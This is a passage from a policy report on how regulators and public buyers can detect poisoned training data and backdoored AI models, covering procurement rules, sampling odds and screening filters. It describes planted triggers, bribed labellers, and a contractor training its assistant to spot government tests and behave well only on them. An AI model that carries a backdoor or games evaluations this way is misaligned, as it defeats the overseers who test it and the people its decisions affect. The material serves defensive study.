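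Privacy law makes some attacks harder to detect than others. To find the false pneumonia labels, the manufacturer needs only totals for each hospital and machine, and then some de-identified X-rays for outside radiologists to read. Somebody trying to catch the fake patients would have to notice that the same people, or the same script, kept appearing at different clinics. They would need to compare identifiable records, or at least very detailed notes, and privacy law is a real obstacle to doing so.

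Privacy also affects how some manufacturers train their models. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the parameters. The manufacturer never receives the X-rays, so it can't re-read them or count the labels itself. No law requires every manufacturer to use federated learning, and a manufacturer that uses it could reserve the right to inspect each hospital's labels in its contracts.

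### The case for mandatory adversarial testing

Abtahi and colleagues want regulators to make adversarial testing, including tests of resistance to poisoning, a condition of approval. They argue that existing rules focus on models whose performance drifts over time. Their account of US policy is partly out of date, because they cite FDA documents from 2017, 2021 and 2023 but not the January 2025 draft, which discusses poisoning directly. Their main complaint still holds, since that draft isn't final and its minimum tests wouldn't find poisoned data.

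To test resistance to poisoning, an independent team could take a copy of the training data, relabel a few hundred X-rays and return it to the manufacturer. The manufacturer would then run its usual checks without knowing which X-rays the team had changed. If the checks missed all of them, the manufacturer and the reviewer would have evidence that the checks don't detect this kind of tampering.

Passing the drill would be weaker evidence, because it would show only that the checks can catch the attack the team chose, not that the real data are clean. If FDA prescribed one standard attack, manufacturers would have a reason to prepare for it and ignore others. The drill would also not guard against a manufacturer that plants a backdoor itself. Nobody has tried such a requirement on real submissions, so its costs and benefits are guesswork, especially for small companies.

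Abtahi and colleagues also propose monitoring devices after sale, using a method they call MEDLEY. A hospital would run several models, such as rival vendors' products or older versions of the same product, on the same patients. Staff would investigate if the models began to disagree unusually often about one group of patients. Some disagreement is normal, since even expert radiologists differ on about 3–5% of cases. The team acknowledges that it hasn't tested the method's cost or false alarm rate. The method would fail if the rival models had all learned from the fifth hospital's labels.

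A mandatory drill seems reasonable for manufacturers that rely on outside hospitals or labelling firms, because it tests controls they currently only have to describe. FDA could get some of the benefit sooner and more cheaply by using the draft to ask for label counts for each combination of hospital and machine, and for an independent re-reading of a few dozen images from each. Either check would probably have exposed the 400 false labels in the example, but neither would find a nine-pixel mark on correctly labelled X-rays.

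## Checking a system that a government is buying

The FDA can refuse the pneumonia software only on grounds the law provides. A public hospital choosing between three such products has more freedom. It can announce that every bidder must show its label counts for each hospital and machine, and reject any bidder that won't, without having to prove that anything is wrong with the software.

### What a buyer can ask for that a regulator can't

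A regulator's powers come from a statute, which also limits them. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a notified body must exhaust other reasonable means before it can see a model's parameters. A buyer's powers come from a contract, so it can ask for anything the seller will agree to:

- Terms: the supplier hashes its training data on the day of delivery and keeps a copy until the contract ends.
- Access: the agency runs its own tests on the system, as often as it likes.
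- Audit: the agency's staff visit the labelling firm and compare its labels with the original documents.
- Refusal: the agency picks another bidder, or stops using the system, without waiting for proof of sabotage.

A city that wants 50 chatbot licences will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Public buyers must also usually publish their requirements in advance and treat all bidders alike, so an agency that thinks of a good question after the bids arrive may be too late to require an answer. Many agencies buy through a reseller or integrator, which may know little about how the developer trained the model.

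### The White House memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, sets the general rules for American civilian purchases. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, applies to contracts whose solicitations were issued since the end of September 2025. Contracts must let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly, and vendors must provide the access and time to do so. For its independent evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself. The agency should keep this data from the vendor and make it resemble, as closely as it can, what the system will handle in use.

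Keeping the test data secret stops a vendor from training its model on the answers. The instruction to make tests realistic helps in measuring accuracy but makes a backdoor harder to find, because a realistic test will rarely contain the trigger. OMB's memorandum doesn't mention data poisoning. It encourages agencies to obtain documentation but doesn't specify records of where training data came from.

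OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) requires agencies buying large language models to request "Model, System, and/or Data Cards" from the vendor. OMB observes that vendors rarely produce all three, so an agency can comply by collecting a model card with only a sentence or two about the data. An agency that wants more can ask about any training done outside the United States, or about changes made by a vendor that didn't develop the model. OMB advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring a vendor to hand over the model's weights.

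These requests serve two principles from a July 2025 presidential order, which requires models to be truthful and politically neutral. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This bans one narrow kind of provider tampering. A developer that secretly made its model recommend the developer's own products would not obviously break the neutrality rule. Agencies should write contracts that let them terminate a vendor that refuses to correct a breach. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

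OMB has also relaxed its rules for software in general. After attackers compromised the software company SolarWinds in 2020, the government created a standard form on which producers attested to secure development practices, as Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* recounts. In January 2026, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, or M-26-05, withdrew the requirement, calling it part of a set of "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Agencies may still use the form and may write contracts that entitle them to a software bill of materials on request, but an assessor can't assume that a file will contain either document. The form dealt with how producers develop software, so losing the requirement matters less for poisoned data than for ordinary software flaws.

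### GSA's contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which many agencies buy. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA's new AI clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", which lets GSA use the clause before completing formal rulemaking.

In the clause, "safeguarding data" refers to government data, meaning what officials type into a language model and what the model produces in reply. It does not cover the text used to train the model, though an assessor could easily misread the phrase as including it. A supplier can therefore protect all government data while running a poisoned model.

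The testing terms are more useful. The final wording, quoted in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), lets the government run its own automated tests for safety, bias, truthfulness and "other factors determined by the Government", which could include planted behaviour. But the clause does not require agencies to look for backdoors. The government can also suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed a performance problem.

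Contractors must also report, within seven days, material changes that make a model more biased, less safe or less truthful. This could reveal a bad update if the contractor noticed the change, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor that was there from the start.

Earlier drafts came closer to addressing tampering. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the draft it circulated in March, would have required contractors to disclose known biases on request, including any that came from "fraudulent/corrupt interests". Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, describe a June version that barred contractors from deliberately embedding partisan judgments through methods that included "training data selection" and fine-tuning. Many commenters found the neutrality rules unworkable, and GSA removed that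 ban from the final clause. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, notes that contractors must still, on request, supply documentation and testing methods tied to the neutrality principles.

### Defence purchases

Neither OMB memorandum on AI is binding on purchases for national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow M-26-04 for those purchases too. Congress has addressed tampering more directly for defence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, section 1512 of the act requires the Defense Department to adopt a security policy that covers all the AI it uses and addresses data poisoning. The policy was due in mid-June 2026, 180 days after 18 December 2025.

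Section 1513 is aimed at what the department buys. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* describes a risk-based security framework that must cover supply chains, "adversarial tampering" and workforce risks. Workforce risks could include an insider who poisons data, whom the EU AI Act arguably does not cover. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq adds that the department must write the finished framework into its procurement regulations and into CMMC, its programme for assessing contractors' cybersecurity.

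AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, classes the section as applying mainly to the government. Under the act, a supplier therefore doesn't owe the department any particular record or test until its contract requires one, so an assessor should check the contract. The tests will depend on what the department writes, and Congress told it to weigh the costs of security requirements against their benefits.

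The 2027 defence bill may add a reporting duty. An early text from the House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying new models rapidly. The two could conflict if faster deployment leaves less time for testing. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A separate Senate bill would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors but make the accompanying guidance voluntary (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

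### European and British terms

European buyers can attach a set of model contractual clauses to an AI purchase. Procurement specialists drafted them with the European Commission's support, and the 2025 edition has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The full version turns the AI Act's data and security duties into promises to the buyer, so it repeats most of the gaps in Articles 10 and 15, including the emphasis on data quality and the words "where appropriate". But a city that signs such a contract in 2026 can enforce those promises immediately, while the Act's own duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest.

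The British government published a voluntary code of practice on AI security in January 2025, and the European standards body ETSI has since developed it into a standard, EN 304 223. The code warns that developers will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all. It therefore says they should document how they obtained public training data and where it came from, preferably with the web address and time of collection. If someone later reports a poisoned page, the developer can then check whether it is in the training set. Developers should also publish hashes for the model components they share and test systems for security before release, though the code doesn't prescribe a test for backdoors.

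The British terms call for a more useful record of where data came from than any of the others. They are voluntary, but a buyer can make them binding by writing them into a contract.

| Terms | Status in late 2026 | Origin of training data | Integrity checks | Tests for planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | In force | Not specified | None | General testing by the agency |
| M-26-04 | In force until December 2027 | Whatever the vendor's card contains | None | None; vendor's bias tests on request |
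| M-26-05 | In force | None | Optional attestation and software list | None |
| GSA clause | In force as a deviation | Mainly who controls the developer | None for training data | Allowed, not required |
| Sections 1512 and 1513 | Law, but suppliers are bound through contracts | Depends on the framework | Depends on the framework | Depends on the framework |
| EU model clauses | Voluntary | General description | Where appropriate | Where appropriate |
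| British code, EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Source and method for public data | Hashes for shared model components | General security testing |

### A benefits agency buys a claims assistant

Suppose a US federal agency hires a contractor through GSA to supply software that summarises disability claims for the officials who decide them. The contractor downloads an open-weight language model, meaning that anyone can copy its parameters. The model's training data is not public. The contractor then fine-tunes the model on 20,000 example summaries written by a labelling firm.

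A clinic that sells dubious medical reports bribes someone at the labelling firm. That person writes 250 examples whose summaries describe the clinic's reports as thorough and convincing. The finished assistant describes the reports the same way whenever it sees the clinic's name, and officials approve claims they should have questioned.

GSA's final clause defines a subcontractor as a firm that handles government data in connection with the contract, so whether it covers the labelling firm depends on which documents the firm used. If the firm worked from real claims, it probably qualifies, and the contractor must pass the clause's duties on to it. If the firm wrote 20,000 fictional claims instead, it never handled government data and the clause may not cover it, even though those claims shape the assistant's behaviour just as much as real ones would.

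The agency might test the assistant on 500 recent claims. If the clinic's reports appear in one claim out of 2,000, the test will probably contain none of them. Even if one turned up, a reviewer would see a slightly too generous summary, which is a common mistake.

The agency could do much better by asking for the 20,000 examples. Unlike the trillions of words in a pretraining set, they are few enough to examine. An analyst who counted how often each clinic was named would find one in at least 250 examples, always with praise. None of the American civilian terms would require the contractor to hand over the examples, but an agency is free to make that a condition of the contract.

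Now suppose the labelling firm is honest but the downloaded model already contains a backdoor. The agency asks for a model card, and the contractor forwards the developer's card, which is accurate as far as the developer knows. GSA's clause requires the contractor to use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors, but a developer that merely posted the model online may not be one. The contractor has no earlier clean copy to compare with its download.

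When a model's weights are open, the agency can download the same model and examine it without asking anybody, so OMB's reluctance to make vendors disclose weights doesn't matter in that case.

The contractor might also cheat. It could train the assistant to recognise a government test and take special care with the answers, much as Volkswagen's cars recognised an emissions test. A buyer is better placed to prevent this than a notified body, which may receive a clean copy of the data. In the March draft, GSA wanted to test the production system that officials use, and it had no obligation to reveal its questions. A contractor that can't tell a test from ordinary work has little opportunity to cheat. But 500 claims sent in ten minutes from one account are easy to recognise, so the agency should mix its test claims with real ones over several weeks.

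That precaution wouldn't expose a backdoor with a secret trigger, so the remaining protection is legal. OMB tells agencies to identify the neutrality requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", and a contractor that knowingly lies about something material to payment risks triple damages under the US False Claims Act. An agency could also identify statements about training data as material. The risk of damages might deter the contractor's managers, and the Act rewards an employee who reports them.

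### Whether a supplier's signature is enough

Under several of these terms, a supplier can prove compliance with a signed statement. GSA's clause, for example, allows a contractor to rely partly on attestations from its subcontractors.

The main argument for accepting signatures is cost. A firm with six employees can complete a form in an afternoon, but it can't audit the pretraining data of a model it downloaded. If agencies demanded such audits, small firms would stop bidding and the largest developers would face less competition. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, warned GSA about disproportionate compliance burdens and said it was unworkable to pass duties down to open-weight developers. Many of those developers have no contract with anyone in the supply chain. Signatures are also quick, whereas an agency that waits a year for an audit may end up with an outdated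 model.

OMB went further in M-26-05 and argued that even the signatures were a distraction, because they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. The argument has some merit, since signed forms can make an agency feel that it has checked a product nobody has tested. But OMB replaced the requirement with each agency's own judgment, and an agency without specialists may now ask for less evidence and run no more tests than before.

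Relying on signatures is harder to justify for tampering than for most other risks. Lawfare criticised M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate their own performance. Letson and colleagues similarly point out that the attestation route in GSA's June draft depends heavily on other companies' statements being accurate and complete. In the claims example, the labelling firm's manager would sign in good faith because the bribed employee told nobody. The developer of the downloaded model would also sign in good faith, and the cheating contractor would lie.

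A signature's value depends on what the supplier signs. "We follow secure development practices" is almost impossible to disprove, but an investigator can check, even years later, a claim such as "We received 20,000 examples from this firm on 3 March, this is their hash, and we have kept a copy." Keeping this record takes a small firm very little effort, because hashing a file takes seconds. It wouldn't reveal the bribed employee's work, but it would prevent the contractor from quietly replacing the examples once somebody became suspicious.

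GSA might also need a legal basis to require a general certificate that training data are free of tampering. Under the acquisition regulation, as GSA (2026) revised it in January, the agency's rules can't require a certification from a contractor unless federal procurement law allows it. Even if GSA could require the certificate, no honest supplier could confidently sign it.

### Excluding suppliers by country

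Some governments avoid the detection problem by refusing products from countries they distrust. OMB's M-25-22 sets a policy of buying American AI where the law permits. King & Spalding's *FY 2026 NDAA* (2026) reports that the defence act expands procurement bans tied to foreign adversaries.

GSA's first draft, in March, prohibited foreign AI systems and any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. Taken literally, this could have excluded a model because one contributor to an open-source library lived in Canada. The June draft replaced the ban with criteria about who controls the model and whether a foreign government could compel its operator to disclose data or compromise its security. It allowed incidental foreign components that didn't introduce such risks. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments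 show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

A reasonable argument for such rules is that if a government can order a company to plant a backdoor, and the buyer cannot reliably find one, refusing that company's products reduces the risk without any test. The buyer only needs to know who developed the model and who controls the developer, which is much easier to establish than what the model learned.

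But the rule addresses only one possible culprit. The bribed employee in the claims example could work in Ohio. A stranger anywhere can plant text on a web page that an American developer collects. An American company can also train a model in California on text generated by a foreign model, and the subliminal learning experiments suggest that a trait could pass through that text if the two models share a base. OMB's optional question about training "outside the United States" wouldn't necessarily reveal the foreign model's role, since the training took place in California.

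A developer's nationality can also be a poor guide to how much a buyer can check. GSA's final clause partly reflects this, since contractors don't have to pass the foreign-control requirements down to "fully open" models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Open-weight models are not exempt. The distinction makes sense for tampering because outsiders can search published data for planted text, though someone still has to do so. An agency that chose a closed American model over a fully open Swiss one, such as Apertus, might gain some protection from foreign pressure but lose the chance to inspect the training data.

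## The odds of finding rare tampering by sampling and test sets

A buyer who obtains a supplier's training data still has to decide how much of it to read. Nobody can read a billion web pages, so inspectors usually read a sample. The chance that the sample exposes tampering depends on four numbers:

- N, the number of records in the dataset
- k, the number of records that somebody altered
- n, the number of records that the inspector draws at random and reads
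- r, the chance that the inspector recognises an altered record on reading it

A record drawn at random is an altered one with probability k/N. The inspector then recognises it with probability r, so each draw has a probability of rk/N of producing a find and 1 − rk/N of producing nothing. To get the chance that all n draws produce nothing, multiply 1 − rk/N by itself n times. Whatever is left over is the chance of at least one find:

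chance of at least one find ≈ 1 − (1 − rk/N)^n

The result is approximate because inspectors don't read the same record twice, which makes their real odds slightly better. As a rule of thumb, inspectors need to read about 3N/(rk) records for a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered record. A sample of that size would turn up three on average.

### Three worked cases

| Case | Records read | Chance if r = 1 | Chance if r = 0.1 | Records for a 95% chance (r = 1; r = 0.1) |
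|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 altered documents in a billion | 10,000 | 0.25% | 0.025% | 12 million; 120 million |
| 100 altered scans in 100,000 | 500 | 39% | 4.9% | 3,000; 30,000 |
| Test set in which 0.1% of cases contain the trigger | 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 3,000; 30,000 |

The first case uses the 250 documents that worked in the pretraining experiment by Souly and colleagues. At a minute per document, one person would need about 100 working years to read 12 million, assuming they never missed an altered one. A few radiologists could read 3,000 scans, though probably not 30,000.

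In the third scenario, the developer holds back 1,000 cases for testing, and the trigger occurs naturally in one case out of 1,000. The test set will probably contain at least one such case, but if the model gets it wrong, measured accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points, for example from 90% to 89.9%. The margin of error at that accuracy is about 1.9 points either way, so nobody would notice the drop. A larger test set would contain more triggered cases, but they would still move the score by 0.1 points, and shrinking the margin of error to that size would take about 350,000 cases. Breaking the results down by patient group and equipment, as FDA's draft guidance asks, helps mainly when the trigger is one of those characteristics.

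The formula also assumes that the inspector samples the data the developer really used, and has an independent chance of recognizing each altered record. If all 100 scans carry the same faint mark and the radiologist can't see it, r is zero and a bigger sample doesn't help.

### How often readers recognise an altered image

Experts do poorly even when they know what to look for, so a value of 0.1 for r is less pessimistic than it may look. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, asked four radiologists to judge whether chest X-rays were real or AI-generated. The radiologists caught 45% of the synthetic images, but only 34% of those the AI had produced from a real X-ray. They also called 7.6% of the real X-rays synthetic.

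Suppose the 100 altered scans in the second case were synthetic images of the harder kind. A radiologist who read 500 scans would have a 16% chance of catching one and would wrongly flag about 38 real scans. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 8,800 scans and produce about 670 false alarms.

A high r doesn't help if the reader flags real records just as often. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, 24 reviewers with PhD-level expertise averaged 50.5% accuracy at telling forged laboratory images from authentic ones, about the same as chance.

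These experiments used generated pictures, so they don't give a value of r for false labels or planted text. A developer could measure its own r by testing its inspectors with the drill suggested for medical devices. If a file gives only a sample size, the assessor should also ask for the developer's r and the number of false alarms.

### China's inspection rule

None of the rules described so far sets a sample size for inspecting training data, but China's do. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), also known as GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It covers chatbots, image generators and similar services offered to the public, and describes two checks on each type of training data, such as text or images:

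- People examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must pass.
- Software, such as keyword lists and classifiers, examines at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must pass.

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the predecessor known as TC260-003, has the same figures but applies them to the training data as a whole. An item passes if it contains none of the document's 31 listed risks, which include incitement to subversion, discrimination and violations of copyright or privacy. Providers may assess the data themselves.

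If somebody has planted 250 documents in a billion, a sample of 4,000 reviewed by people has a 0.1% chance of including one. The software would examine 100 million documents, probably including about 25 of the planted ones. But it checks for the listed risks, and a planted document that reads like routine technical writing contains none of them. Even if the software flagged all 25, the dataset could still pass, because the rules allow two million failures in the software's sample and 160 in the human reviewers' sample.

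The rule's pass rate is meant for estimating how common a problem is rather than for finding rare tampering, and a modest sample is enough for such an estimate. If 4% of the 4,000 items fail, the true share is probably within 0.6 percentage points of that. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of online hostility to AI, calculated that 382 posts were enough to estimate a share of about 65,000 posts to within five percentage points. A sample of 382 documents would have about a one in 10,000 chance of including one of the 250.

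Finding no bad documents in a sample is weak evidence that a dataset is free of rare tampering. Inspectors who found nothing wrong in a random sample of 4,000 documents could be 95% confident that less than 0.075% of the dataset was bad. In a dataset of a billion documents, nearly 750,000 could still be bad.

The 2025 standard also requires providers to sample each source separately, such as a website or a data supplier, and to reject any source with more than 5% illegal or harmful content. This is a more promising way to find tampering. If 250 of a small website's 1,000 pages give dangerous false medical advice, a reader who checks 20 pages at random will almost certainly see at least one. The standard's list of risks includes "false and harmful information", so such pages could count toward the 5% limit. An attacker could stay under the limit by spreading the pages over many sites.

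Two companion standards explicitly address poisoning. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) recommends that providers detect poisoned data, including data planted to cause errors on particular inputs, and repair it or filter it out. But this item is optional in the final assessment, so a provider can pass without doing it.

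The rules for labelling are stricter. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), a second person must approve every label meant to make a model's answers safer, so the chance of catching a tampered label no longer depends on whether it is sampled, only on r. Other labels get a manual spot check in each batch. The organisation must also record who made each label that it later corrects. An assessor can use these records to see whether one labeller accounts for an unusual share of the corrections.

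### Choosing which records to read

An inspector can improve the odds without reading more scans by sampling from the sources most likely to have been tampered with. Suppose the 100,000 scans came from 20 hospitals, with 5,000 from each, and all 100 altered scans came from one hospital. An inspector who suspects the right hospital and reads 500 of its scans is almost certain to draw an altered one. If r is 0.1, the inspector has a 63% chance of recognising at least one, compared with 4.9% for a random sample of 500 from all the hospitals.

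Reading 25 scans from every hospital would give a 40% chance of drawing an altered scan, about the same as reading 500 scans drawn from the whole dataset. The benefit of sampling a single source depends on having a good reason to suspect it, for example because one contractor labelled all its scans and nobody checked them.

For web text, the inspector might concentrate on pages with comments that appeared shortly before collection. If those pages made up a million of the billion documents and contained all 250 planted ones, the inspector would need to check 12,000 documents instead of 12 million for a 95% chance of finding at least one. An inspector who picks the wrong pages has no chance, so it makes sense to spend part of the effort on a random sample of the rest.

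### Screening every record

Software can examine every record, so detection doesn't depend on whether a sample happens to include the tampered ones. Developers already do this on a large scale. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter that removes text related to biological threats from pretraining data. Checking documents against a list of terms takes little compute and clears about 92% of them, so only the rest need further review. This works because the developer knows which topic to look for, whereas someone looking for tampering usually doesn't know what the attacker planted.

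General quality filters are poor at catching deliberate tampering. Some opponents of AI run a service called Poison Fountain, which feeds faulty text and code to the programs that collect training data. Zhang and colleagues found fabricated facts, misused programming functions or broken logic in 66.5% of its code samples. A public set of training data filters let through 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of real code. Zhang and colleagues also tested "tarpits", which trap collection programs in endless generated pages. Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the share of tarpit text that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%.

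The team found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a published training dataset. This is also evidence that outside planting happens beyond the laboratory. The team did not measure whether any of this material changed a model's behaviour.

Filters designed to find poison do much better, at least against known attacks. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that poisoned examples must reinforce one another to teach a model anything. Their tool screens image-text pairs for signs of this, such as a phrase that recurs beside pictures that have little in common. Across 19 attack variants, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples while also removing 5.4% of the clean ones. The best rival filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones.

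TraceGuard had some serious failures that its average results don't show. It caught every poisoned example of one attack in the main comparison, but when that dataset was rebuilt with different amounts of poison, it caught none at any of the four tested rates below 5%. Against another attack, it removed 91% of the poisoned examples, but the remaining 9% were enough for the attack to work as well as before. It also removed between 5% and 20% of the examples from datasets with no poison, so a flag does not prove tampering.

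### What false alarms cost

Suppose a filter with TraceGuard's average rates screened the 100,000 scans. It would flag about 98 of the 100 altered scans and 5,400 unaltered ones, so about one flagged scan in 56 would be altered. A radiologist who recognised every altered scan would need to read only about 170 flagged scans to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one, instead of 3,000 scans drawn at random. If they recognised only one altered scan in ten (r = 0.1), they would need to read about 1,700. Screening is therefore very useful for choosing which scans people should read, even if most of the scans it flags are unaltered.

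If 250 documents in a billion were planted, the same filter would flag 54 million honest documents, or about 220,000 for each planted one. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), which concerns documents that a model looks up while answering, makes the general point that false alerts outnumber real ones when poisoning is rare, unless the false alarm rate is extremely low. In this example, the rate would have to be below one in four million.

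A developer with plenty of web text might delete everything the filter flags, but a hospital that did so could lose its few examples of a rare disease. When Li and colleagues ran their tool on a mixed dataset with no poison, it removed 41% of the examples from one source and 6% from another.

### Duplicates and outliers

Simpler tools look for records that are suspiciously alike or unusually different from the rest. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes attacks on models that read a table of labelled examples at the time of use. A search for rows with identical features flagged every targeted row. It raised false alarms less than 1% of the time on most clean datasets, but 29% of the time on a set of mammography data, where many honest rows had identical features but conflicting labels. Running such a check on trusted data of the same kind before relying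 on it would show how often it raises false alarms.

Duplicate checks also miss attacks that don't copy anything exactly. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) reports that a filter based partly on duplicates missed about half the poisoned passages in a collection that a model searches for answers. Other defences it compared missed almost none, but their false alarm rates differed by a factor of more than 100. A supplier that quotes the share of poison its tool catches therefore needs to quote its false alarm rate too.

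Filtering out unusual text can catch fewer planted examples than discarding data at random. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that flags text a language model predicts poorly. At a false alarm rate of up to 5%, it caught 0% to 2.8% of the planted examples, while discarding 5% of the data at random would have caught about 5%. The planted text was easier to predict than the honest text, so the filter was less likely to flag it. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most versions of three outlier detectors and an AI judge caught no planted examples.

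Comparing records for similarity is more useful once someone has found the first few altered ones. *SAGE* (2026) describes a tool that compares the rest of a dataset with confirmed examples. In three kinds of attack on image collections, the tool found most of the poisoned images from two confirmed ones. It also needed verified clean images from every category. When those clean images were an uneven mix, it needed about five poisoned ones and wrongly removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. An inspector who recognised every altered scan would have to read about 4,700 of the 100,000 scans for a 95% chance of finding two altered ones.

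## How software supply chains are checked and what those checks missed

Checking a modern program is much like inspecting a billion training documents. The program contains more code than any customer could read, and strangers wrote much of it. Customers usually receive it in compiled form, which only specialists can read. The industry has therefore developed checks on how developers make and deliver a release, so that users don't have to judge every line. AI rules have borrowed some of these checks, such as hashes and bills of materials. Unlike most defences against data poisoning, the software checks have faced real attackers.

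### From source code to a finished release

Suppose a small team maintains a software library that hospital programs use to open medical images. A careful release has six steps:

1. Reviewed source: a programmer proposes a change to the code, a second programmer reads and approves it, and the version control system records who did what.
2. Controlled build: a dedicated server, not somebody's laptop, turns the approved source into a program that computers can run.
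3. Signed output: the server signs the finished file, so that users can tell whether anyone has changed it since.
4. Build record: the server also signs an attestation, a statement of which source it used and how it built the file.
5. Bill of materials: the team lists the other components inside the release.
6. Independent rebuild: somebody outside the team builds the same source on another machine and compares the results.

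A signature proves that whoever controlled the signing key or account signed this exact file, but not that they knew what was in it. Sigstore, a free public service, makes signing easier. A developer or build server proves its identity through an existing account and gets a certificate that lasts only minutes, so nobody has to guard a secret key for years. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, where a project can look for signatures it didn't make. An attacker who takes over the account can still sign any file.

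In-toto, an open framework, covers the whole chain of steps. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the required steps and who may perform each one. Each person or machine then signs a list of the files it received and the files it produced, with their hashes. A user can check that the output of one step matches the input of the next, which reveals any file swapped in between. But if someone allowed to perform a step does something malicious during it, the record will still be valid.

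SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework for grading build records. SLSA's *Build* specification starts at level 0, which requires nothing, and adds three more:

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A record of how the developer built the software | Against mistakes; the record is "trivial to bypass or forge" |
| L2 | A hosted platform runs the build, then generates and signs the record | Against tampering after the build |
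| L3 | The platform also stops builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Against tampering during the build |

Even at L3, the record shows only that the platform faithfully built the source it received. The current version, 1.2, adds a separate set of levels that cover how changes get into the source.

A build is reproducible if repeating it under the same conditions gives a bit-for-bit identical file. Malka (2025) explains in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* that this is hard because many build processes contain some randomness. When it works, it is the best evidence that a particular file came from a particular source, and nobody has to trust the original build server. But if the source is malicious, a rebuild will reproduce the malicious program.

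The software bill of materials, or SBOM, grew partly out of efforts to track open-source licences. It became a security measure in US policy with Executive Order 14028 in 2021, and the FDA's rule for medical devices followed. An SBOM helps trace a known flaw but doesn't test any component.

### What US and EU rules require

NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* recommends high-level practices that developers can build into their own processes. NIST says the framework aims to reduce the number of vulnerabilities in released software, limit the harm they cause and address their root causes. The latest final version, 1.1, dates from February 2022, and NIST added a companion profile for generative AI in July 2024. It issued a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025 and took comments until the end of January. OMB has withdrawn the general requirement for federal software suppliers to attest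 that they follow such practices.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is binding, but only its reporting duties, which began on 11 September 2026, apply to manufacturers so far. The full product rules apply from December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and weaknesses that attackers are already exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for an exploited weakness, or within a month for an incident.

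An incident is severe if it could introduce malicious code into a product or weaken the product's ability to protect the integrity of important functions. A backdoor in a model's weights isn't obviously "malicious code", but it could meet the second criterion, so an AI company whose product falls under the act would probably have to report sabotage it discovered. The early warning must state whether the manufacturer suspects a malicious act.

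The reporting duty depends on the manufacturer knowing about the problem. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that the duty covers old products, including ones the manufacturer no longer supports, but doesn't require anyone to search them for problems.

From December 2027, manufacturers must also check that third-party components don't compromise their product's security, test the product regularly and protect programs and data against unauthorised changes. They must draw up an SBOM covering at least the "top-level dependencies", meaning the components the product uses directly, but they don't have to publish it.

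### SolarWinds: a valid signature on a malicious build

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that companies and US government agencies used to manage their networks. According to SolarWinds' account in Krebs on Security (2021), intruders first got into its development systems on 4 September 2019. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* finds signs that by October they were testing their ability to insert code by adding empty sections.

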